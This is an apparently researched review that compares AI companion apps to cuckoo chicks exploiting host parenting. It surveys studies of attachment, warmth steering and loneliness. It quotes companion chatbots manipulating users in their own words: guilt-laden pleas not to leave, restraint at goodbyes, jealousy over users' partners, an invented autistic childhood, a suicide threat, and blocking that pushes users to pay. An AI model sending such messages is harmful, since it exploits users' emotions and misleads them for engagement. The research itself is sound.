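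In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) expected common cuckoo calls to be similarly effective on barn swallows. They worked in a nature reserve in northeastern China, where cuckoos mainly parasitize Oriental reed warblers. An earlier study found that cuckoos had parasitized 62 of 373 warbler nests there. Swallows are rare hosts, and an earlier check of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoos, though the researchers saw one case of parasitism a year in a nearby village from 2021 to 2024.

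They fixed a speaker within 30 cm of each swallow nest, left the swallows' own chicks in place and filmed the parents for an hour per treatment. The first hour was always silent. In the others, in random order, the speaker played one of three recordings:

- swallow chicks from ten nests;
- cuckoo chicks from ten Oriental reed warbler nests;
- one cuckoo chick from a swallow nest, used only in 2023.

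The experiment covered 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023, when the recording of the cuckoo from the swallow nest was played at 45 nests. The table combines the results from all years. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the recordings had no effect.

| Comparison | Male parents | Female parents |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos from warbler nests vs. silence | Fed less often (*p* < 0.001) | Fed less often (*p* = 0.037) |
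| Cuckoos from warbler nests vs. swallow chicks | Fed less often (*p* < 0.001) | Fed less often (*p* = 0.013) |
| Cuckoo from swallow nest vs. silence | Fed less often (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference |
| Cuckoo from swallow nest vs. swallow chicks | Fed less often (*p* = 0.020) | No clear difference |

None of the cuckoo recordings increased feeding. Tian and colleagues conclude that the call suits the cuckoo's usual hosts and can backfire with others. They suggest that males may be more sensitive to calls, or that females made up for their partners' reduced effort, but they tested neither explanation.

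The recordings differed slightly in volume. At 2.5 m the swallow calls measured 65.8 decibels, the cuckoos from warbler nests 62.3 and the cuckoo from the swallow nest 59.5. Lower volume could explain why cuckoo calls drew less feeding than swallow calls, but not why they drew less than silence. The comparison with silence has a different weakness. The silent hour always came first, and the parents may have changed their behavior as the session went on. The result for the cuckoos from warbler nests is fairly convincing because it appears in both comparisons.

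The other cuckoo recording is much weaker evidence. The researchers recorded only one chick, on a phone, and its calls may not be typical of cuckoos in swallow nests. It was also about 20 days old, while the cuckoos from warbler nests were 12 days old.

The experiment also had no control sound that was unfamiliar but unrelated to begging, so the swallows may have been reacting to a strange noise near the nest. Even the swallow recordings had no consistent effect on feeding, so a speaker may not be a good substitute for a hungry chick. Since the swallows still had their own brood, the study does not show how they would treat a cuckoo alone in the nest, and some cuckoos do survive to leave swallow nests.

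Studies of other hosts give the general conclusion some support. Rivers (2014) found that Bell's vireos, small North American songbirds, fed a single foreign chick less than a normal brood of four, probably because its begging did not match that of their own young. According to Blair, the shiny cowbird calls that worked on great tits did not increase feeding by baywings in South America. Baywings did feed more in response to the calls of the screaming cowbird, which specializes in them and sounds more like their chicks. If people differ as much in what they respond to, an AI companion that strongly attracts its regular users may have little effect on others or even put them off.

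## How companion apps appeal for attachment and care

A companion app's character can both beg for care and offer it, while a cuckoo chick only begs. De Freitas recommends measuring the effects of begging and offering separately, because a user who wants comfort may behave differently from one who feels responsible for the AI.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) recorded many examples of appeals for both attachment and care in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The table sorts messages from the study by whether each one seems to address the attachment system or the caregiving system.

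| Signal | Example | System |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | "I'm always here for you whenever you need me" | Attachment |
| Validation | Calling a user's habit of giving up "a very smart thing to do" | Attachment |
| Memory | Bringing up a small detail from days earlier | Attachment |
| Empathy | Claiming to have had the same trouble with family | Attachment |
| Expressed need | Asking over and over whether the user's love is real | Caregiving |
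| Loneliness | "I've missed you" | Caregiving |
| Jealousy | "Why are you with a person and not me right now?" | Caregiving, but also a form of control |
| Fear of abandonment | Wondering if the user will leave once life improves | Caregiving |

The division is not strict. "I've missed you" asks for sympathy, but it also comforts anyone who wants to feel missed.

### Messages that offer comfort

Companies advertise the qualities that people look for in an attachment figure. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) quotes slogans that call Replika "the AI companion who cares" and Nomi "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) suggests, based on earlier research, that an AI's constant availability and lack of judgment especially attract people with an anxious attachment style, who worry that others won't be there for them.

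One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether she would die alone with her cats. It told her she would meet plenty of people and added, "you have me". She said this made it seem less like a tool and more like a person. When she later talked about going out to meet people, it encouraged her to go. Another participant's companion was less supportive of her other relationships. When her parents objected to her going to a concert, it suggested they might not understand her and promised to always stay by her side.

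A companion can also invent a past to match the user's. When one participant complained that his family did not understand his autism, his companion replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. He felt that this helped them relate to each other, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

General assistants also offer this kind of comfort. Kaffee and colleagues sent 368 messages, many of them emotional or affectionate, to four models from 2025. The replies encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

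*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user's attachment grows during a conversation. An AI played the user in chats of up to 12 turns with eight models from four companies. The simulated user began with something ordinary, such as a question about homework, and in some chats went on to treat the model as one of the most important relationships in its life. Two AI systems judged the replies, and one of them was the model that had played the user. According to the main judge, all eight models reinforced attachment more when the user pressed for it.

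The judges agreed on how the models ranked but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between escalating and ordinary chats. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the effect. Models from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests that training choices matter more than model size.

### Messages that ask for care

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes companions that behave like anxiously attached partners, sending worried messages and showing distress when the user is away. A needy companion acts like a distressed child and puts the user in the role of parent, which is when an app most resembles a begging chick.

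One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion each morning that she loved it. It kept asking whether she meant this or was only there because it met some need of hers, however often she swore that she meant it. A man mentioned to his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" when he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

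Participants said these pleas made them feel obliged to look after the companion. The woman reasoned that an AI might need company more than its user does, because it could feel alive only while they were talking. She believed this even though she suspected its unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat.

A companion's jealousy is harder to classify because it can sound like a request for reassurance or an attempt at control. One participant started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" to placate her companion. When she visited him, the companion sent her notifications asking where she was and telling her "I could be better", which she disliked.

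In the most extreme appeal, a Character.AI character threatened to kill itself if the user left. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book that the first user had not read. The threat frightened her. The relationship ended, but she said she was scared to try another one with an AI.

One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and her efforts to win it back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. This is an example of what Muldoon and Parke call the engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

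Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how people reacted, but not what the companies intended. The sample was also small and included some people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues opened new accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025, followed the same script on each and recorded anything that presented the character as human. Of 171 instances, 61 implied that the character had feelings, desires or other internal states, while only 15 were claims to understand the user's emotions. Characters expressed vulnerability and longing from the start of the first conversation.

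Some features continue the appeal outside the chat. Replika has a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The character also appears behind the app's subscription screens and responds happily when the user buys something for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot assign levels to the relationship, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".

The researchers also told each character that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's and Replika's characters asked why. HiWaifu's message was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. One reply from each app is not enough to estimate how often such appeals occur.

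### How apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from AI companions and in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate exceeded 50% in the longest conversations, so an app often has a chance to respond before an engaged user leaves.

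The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and agreed almost perfectly on which ones were manipulative:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: none

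The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The researchers included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it to behave differently. Its result shows that an AI companion can let people leave, but one app is too few to establish that its purpose or legal form explains this.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Many people would accept "You're leaving already?" from a friend, so the number of replies counted as manipulative depends partly on a strict definition of manipulation. But even without the replies that used this tactic, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps were manipulative.

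Appeals for care were less common. About 21% of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the character. These replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, so the audit cannot show whether characters plead more with users who have talked to them for months.

### Which replies kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

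The table shows how long they stayed and how many more messages they sent. The last column comes from a later experiment in which other participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent the message.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Mean messages sent afterward | Mean seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit |
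|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protest: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea of need: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

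(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% and was not part of the experiment.)

All five messages kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The hint had by far the largest effect, but it added less than a minute and a half of conversation. Some of the difference may have little to do with emotion, because the friendly farewell closes the conversation, whereas a person who gets the hint has to reply to find out what Jessie wanted to say. The experiment did not test a harmless question, such as one about the user's evening plans, which might also have drawn a few more messages.

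The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply and analyzed whether those feelings explained the effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. The plea of need seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

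De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which participants sent at least one more message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the plea of need, 54% replied politely and 21% reacted negatively. One person reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough", while another wrote, "you're going to stop existing lol".

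### Longer conversations and the cost to the company

A third experiment tested whether a longer chat beforehand makes people easier to keep in the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 adults talk to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes, then showed them either the hint or a neutral farewell. The hint again increased engagement, but the length of the earlier chat made no difference. This makes sense because the hint appeals to curiosity, which does not require a bond. The researchers did not test whether a longer chat strengthens the plea of need.

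In the fourth experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an AI from a fictional company and rated their reactions. Compared with a neutral goodbye, the plea of need raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70, the intention to speak badly of the app from 35 to 62, and agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit from 17 to 31. Restraint had slightly larger effects on all three. The hint had no clear effect on any of them, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye.

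People who imagine quitting an app may not actually quit, particularly if they are attached to a character. But some of the dislike was real. A participant in the experiment with Jessie posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other commenters called the AI's farewell "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive".

Based on these figures, a company that wanted to lengthen conversations would use hints and avoid pleas. Yet the audited apps used pleas in 21% of manipulative replies and hints in only 16%. It may be that nobody chose the tactics for their effect, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from developers' instructions or from training. Or regular users may respond to a plea differently from people who have just met the character.

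### Whether apps capture the caregiving system

De Freitas cites the farewell audit as direct evidence for his proposal that apps capture the caregiving system. The audit shows that apps send appeals for care, but not that users respond by caring. The experiment with Jessie comes closer to testing the proposal, and its results mostly count against it. Besides the finding on guilt, the plea of need kept people no longer than "You're leaving already?", which expresses no need. Polite replies were also almost equally common, at 54% and 55%.

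These results do not rule out the proposal. The guilt questions measured remorse over trying to end the conversation, and a person can want to comfort a sad character without feeling remorse. The researchers also counted both ordinary manners and reassurance as polite replies, so that category may include some caregiving.

Some people who already have a bond with an AI show signs of caregiving, but signs of attachment are more common. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users in China. They found emotional dependence in 42 of them, and 33 described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Only five spoke of guilt, for instance over neglecting the AI, and only four spoke of comforting it or responding to its moods. Some of this gap may be due to the questions, since the interviewers asked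 how people would feel if the AI forgot them, but the topics they list do not include the AI's own needs.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found guilt and a sense of obligation in Reddit posts about AI companions, probably written by teenagers. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent these feelings. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample cannot show how common such feelings are. Muldoon and Parke explain the contradiction with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's idea of an "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes.

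A 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues suggests that a machine's plea can sway even people with no bond to it. Participants were given the chance to switch off a small humanoid robot called Nao. According to Knox and colleagues, people left the robot on more often when it objected fearfully than when it did not, and many gave compassion as a reason. However, switching off a robot that acts frightened may feel more like causing harm than closing a chat does.

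De Freitas's account may explain the weak result with Jessie. He predicts that appeals for care should hold people longer when they are more attached to the AI, because they have more to lose if it seems to suffer. Researchers could test this by first strengthening the bond through personalization, repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure. No published study seems to have done so. The comparison of 5-minute and 15-minute chats comes closest, but it used the hint. Ten more minutes is also little time to form a bond compared with the month of contact that Kirk and colleagues studied.

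The prediction resembles a finding by Tian and colleagues in birds. The begging calls that get a cuckoo fed by its regular hosts made barn swallows feed their nestlings less. Jessie's plea may have failed for a similar reason, since it reached people who had known the character for 15 minutes. An experiment to test this would have to compare new users with attached ones, and a plea of need with a message that invites a reply just as strongly without expressing need.

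De Freitas also predicts that caring for an AI can draw people away from one another, because they give it care that would otherwise go to friends or family. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after. This prediction is also untested, and people who worry about a character do not always spend more time with it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized that his companion's existence seemed to depend on him and worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. He had no plans to leave, but he found it hard to face the companion and had not spoken to it for about a day.

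## How warmth and repeated exposure change attachment to AI

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials in 2025 to see how attachment to an AI develops over time, one with a single conversation and the other with a month of regular conversations. They also set the AI's warmth at five levels, which makes the trials the nearest thing to a dose test of the idea that AI companions act as supernormal stimuli.

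### How a steering vector sets an AI's warmth

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model toward a particular trait. Kirk and colleagues trained one on about 10,000 prompts, with examples of both warm and cold behavior, and applied it inside Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

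*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* stands for the model's own activations, *v* for the steering vector and *λ* for the dose. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the researchers add the full vector, and the AI jokes, expresses emotion, talks about experiences it cannot have had and shows an interest in the relationship. At −1 they subtract the vector, and the AI becomes formal and impersonal. At +0.5 and −0.5 they add or subtract half of it.

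Instructing a model to be "fairly friendly" would give less control over how warm it is, and a user could override the instruction. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the AI's warmth rose linearly across the scale from −1 to +1. Its replies stayed coherent, so garbled text is unlikely to explain any drop in appeal at the top of the scale.

The vector changes several traits at once, so the trials cannot show whether people responded to the jokes, the simulated emotion or the claims of experience. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models trained to be friendly made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs. If the steering vector had a similar effect, part of the warm AI's appeal may have come from its agreeing with users.

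### The design of the two trials

The longer trial enrolled the 2,028 UK adults whom the researchers had already surveyed about AI companionship. Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% were still taking part at the end, and dropout was similar at every level of warmth. In the other trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

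Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five levels of warmth, with about 400 participants at each level in the longer trial. They also randomized whether participants discussed UK policy or their emotional and personal lives, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the AI on 100-point scales for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The main question measured separation distress by asking how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

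Everyone in both trials talked to an AI at least once, so the results compare kinds and amounts of AI use and cannot show how people would have fared without AI.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effect

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the longer trial. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Warm AI compared with cold AI | Change over the month |
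|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Warm AI's advantage shrank |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Warm AI's advantage shrank |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm AI |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm AI |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Plans to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared with plans before the trial |

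Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and plans to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum, a pattern the averages don't show. There were no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Models released in 2025 had a median warmth of about 0.3 on the same scale, so an ordinary assistant may already be close to the peak.

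Unlike the other measures, participants' belief that AI is conscious kept rising with warmth up to the maximum, although most still thought that it is not. The warm settings raised this belief by 4.9 points on average after a month, while a single session had no clear effect. So people can find a very warm AI less appealing and still become slightly more inclined to think that it has feelings. This could matter when an AI appeals to the caregiving system, but the trials did not test how participants responded to an AI that pleaded with them.

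Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but didn't find it more engaging or likeable. Among AIs without memory, participants rated the warm versions 13 points higher for seeming to remember earlier conversations. Companies advertise memory as a reason to choose a companion, but warmth alone can apparently give users some of the same impression of being remembered.

### Enjoyment of warm AI faded

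In the first conversation, participants rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. As people became used to the warm AI (habituation), their ratings of it fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while their ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19.

Slightly more than half of the shrinking gap came from people growing to like the cold AI. The warm AI lost only about 3 points out of 100 over the month and was still ahead at the end, so the smaller gap doesn't show that people grew tired of warmth.

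AI developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these reactions overestimate how much people will like a warm AI later, because warmth is most appealing at first. A company that compares characters by users' first-day reactions could make the same mistake.

### Sadness at parting increased

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with warmer AI. The estimated rise was about 2.5 points a week at maximum warmth and 1.3 at maximum coldness.

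Most of the increase came in the final week, when the Friday question about sadness referred to losing the AI permanently instead of for the usual weekend break. The rise may therefore reflect a reaction to parting more than a bond that grew steadily all month. It is also a self-report on a single question, and some people may have been sad to see a paid daily routine end. But the routine was the same for everyone, so it would not explain why distress was higher with warm AI.

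Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement often fades as attachment deepens in long human relationships too, so this pattern is not necessarily a bad sign. They argue that the AI relationships differed because participants' sense of being connected and understood fell by about 1.7 points a week. The argument would be stronger with a human comparison, because two strangers who had to talk for ten minutes every weekday, on topics from a list, might also feel less understood after a month.

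The topic of conversation also affected reliance, which here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it had told them. Participants who discussed their personal lives scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, whereas warm AI raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Some of the 8.6-point gap may come from the topics themselves, since a conversation about a career gives a person more to act on than one about government policy. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and a fixed difference between topics would not explain that growth.

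### Why 44% chose to say goodbye

At the end of the study, participants could either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. This choice measured attachment without relying on what people said about their feelings. In the longer trial, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6 points, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye.

People are often polite to machines, so some of these goodbyes may have been good manners. In the single-session trial, 28% of participants also said goodbye, which gives an idea of how many. The higher rate after a month suggests that repeated contact made people more likely to say goodbye. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and those willing to commit to a month of daily conversations may have been more likely to say goodbye from the start.

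The goodbye rate was highest with moderately warm AI but also high with the coldest version, and the warm and cold settings did not differ clearly on average. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a formal system would handle a farewell. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels. A goodbye is therefore a less direct sign of attachment than it seems.

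### Liking, wanting and the dependency pattern

Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure that an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but they can come apart, as when a gambler no longer enjoys the game and still cannot stay away. Kirk and colleagues used ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was to measure liking, and separation distress to measure wanting. They then sorted participants by how each had changed over the month:

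- About 45% liked the AI more and wanted it more.
- About 19% liked it less and wanted it less.
- About 13% liked it more without wanting it more.
- About 23% liked it less but wanted it more.

In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign that dependency may be forming. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants overall and liking fell in about 42%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 29% (0.68 × 0.42) would show both. The observed share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

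Better evidence comes from comparing the randomized groups. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

Warm AI led to one more person with the pattern for every 23 people, compared with cold AI. This is an increase of about 4 percentage points, for example from 21% to 25%. When warm AI on emotional topics was compared with cold AI on politics, there was one more person with the pattern for every 11 people, a difference of about 9 points. An earlier version of the paper gave 20 and 12 instead of 23 and 11, so the estimates depend somewhat on the analysis.

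"Harm" here means that a person's ratings moved in opposite directions, not that they lost sleep, money or friends. Most of the people who showed this pattern with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, describes the results as addiction-like patterns in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The paper itself is more cautious, noting that a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, whereas the warmest AI produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports that a review of 12 studies on bonds with AI did not find adequate evidence of either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

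A month of using warm AI increased participants' plans to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, and discussing emotional topics increased them by 7.4. A single session had no clear effect on plans a month later. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such shifts do not require a companion app or heavy use. It cites a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who discussed personal matters, or whatever they liked, came to prefer AI support more, although nobody had instructed the AI to provide emotional support.

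However, people's plans don't show what they will actually do. Participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues had a fixed schedule and a reason to keep to it, so the researchers could not observe whether people with the dependency pattern would have opened the app more often on their own. This gap is important for the comparison with cuckoos because a host loses out by continuing to feed the chick, whether or not it finds feeding rewarding. The human equivalent would be continuing to give time and attention to an AI companion.

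### No measurable benefit to wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm AI had no clear effect on either score compared with cold AI. The estimated difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13).

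These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks of short conversations. Warm AI improved people's mood for a while after a conversation, but this effect weakened over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was very small (0.09 standard deviations), and it could mean that political conversations did some good rather than that personal ones did harm.

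An average can also hide effects on more vulnerable people. Lonelier people and heavy users of AI were more susceptible to the AI's influence in general. But none of 104 tests gave a clear answer on whether vulnerable groups responded more than others to warmth or emotional topics in particular. The trial recruited from the general population and stopped after a month, whereas many companion app users seek out a character and stay with it for much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, but did not randomly assign them to use the app.

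### Whether the curve shows a supernormal response

Nobody in the trials talked to a human partner, so the curve alone cannot show a supernormal response. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. In deep conversations, people who believed the AI was human felt closer to it than to a human partner, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. This resembles a supernormal response because increasing a natural signal increased its usual effect. When people knew they were talking to an AI, they wrote shorter replies and felt less close, though some closeness remained. Companion app users also know they are talking to an AI, and under that condition the AI did not outperform people.

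The fall in appeal at maximum warmth fits peak shift, which extends a preference only so far. It also resembles the gull chicks' response to the red rod, which rose as the rod got thicker and then declined. A simpler explanation that fits just as well is that people dislike an AI that claims a childhood or declares deep affection after ten minutes, because they know the claims are false. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. In the earlier version of their paper, they went further and suggested that people have some psychological defenses against overtly social AI.

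If peak shift is responsible, people with more experience of cold or critical company should prefer a warmer AI than others do. If implausibility is responsible, a very warm AI should become more appealing once it stops claiming human experiences. The steering vector increased warmth and implausible claims together, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Where the peak falls may also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading systems of 2025, and its displays of affection may have been clumsier. A more capable model might express the same degree of warmth more convincingly, so people could tolerate more warmth and still become attached.

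## Whether companion apps cost or benefit their users

Biologists call a relationship parasitic only if it leaves the host worse off. The common cuckoo's relationship with the reed warbler clearly meets this definition, since a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood. Companion apps are harder to judge because many users feel better after a conversation.

### A cuckoo chick that can help its hosts

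Even brood parasites do not always harm their hosts overall. Great spotted cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of carrion crows in northern Spain, and their chicks grow up beside the young crows instead of evicting them. Canestrari and colleagues (2014), in *From Parasitism to Mutualism*, found that nests with a cuckoo chick were less likely to be lost to predators. The chick releases a foul-smelling secretion when grabbed, which seems to protect the whole nest. But among nests that succeeded, those with a cuckoo produced fewer young crows.

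Whether the crows gain or lose therefore depends on how common predators are. As an invented example, suppose that a successful nest produces three young crows without a cuckoo and two with one. If predators are rare, and 90% of nests succeed without a cuckoo and 95% with one, the crows raise an average of 2.7 young without the cuckoo and 1.9 with it. If predators are common and the success rates are 40% and 70%, the averages are 1.2 without the cuckoo and 1.4 with it. Canestrari and colleagues found that the real balance shifted in this way from season to season.

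A companion app could also help some people and harm others. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone gives up less by using one than someone who would have seen friends.

### Criteria for calling a technology a parasite

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks apply the biological concept of parasitism to phones in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025). They argue that many apps hold people's attention in ways that benefit companies and advertisers but harm users. On their account, a phone can be a parasite without being alive or intending anything. They are objecting to the view of some philosophers that a phone is part of its owner's mind because people rely on it to remember things and find their way.

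Their argument suggests four criteria for companion apps:

- The user has a close and lasting relationship with the product.
- The company gains from that relationship.
- The user is worse off overall.
- The company's gain comes at least partly from what the user loses.

The third criterion requires comparing a user's life with an alternative. Knox and colleagues define harm against two alternatives, life without the AI companion and life with a more responsibly designed one. An app could leave a lonely person better off than having no companion but worse off than a version that made it easy to leave. Only the comparison with no companion matches the biological definition, since biologists measure a host's loss against a nest without a parasite. Comparing the app with a better design is more useful for deciding what companies should change.

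### Relief right after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues asked people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
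| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (no clear change) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when they included them.

They then had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during a session. It also fell over the week, but so did the control group's, so the daily relief did not seem to build up. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group (23% compared with 14%), and those who stayed may have liked the AI more.

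Temporary relief still counts as a benefit. Someone who is lonely every evening and feels a little better after each chat has gained something, even if they are just as lonely the next day.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

To test whether daily chats reduce loneliness over a longer period, the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students'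 mood more than journaling did.

De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students also have many chances to make friends. Li's co-author Elizabeth Dunn suggests AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give care as well as receive it. If she is right, a companion that asks for care might reduce loneliness more than Sam did. It might also draw care away from friends, as De Freitas fears. The trial does not show whether either would happen, because Sam's role was to provide support.

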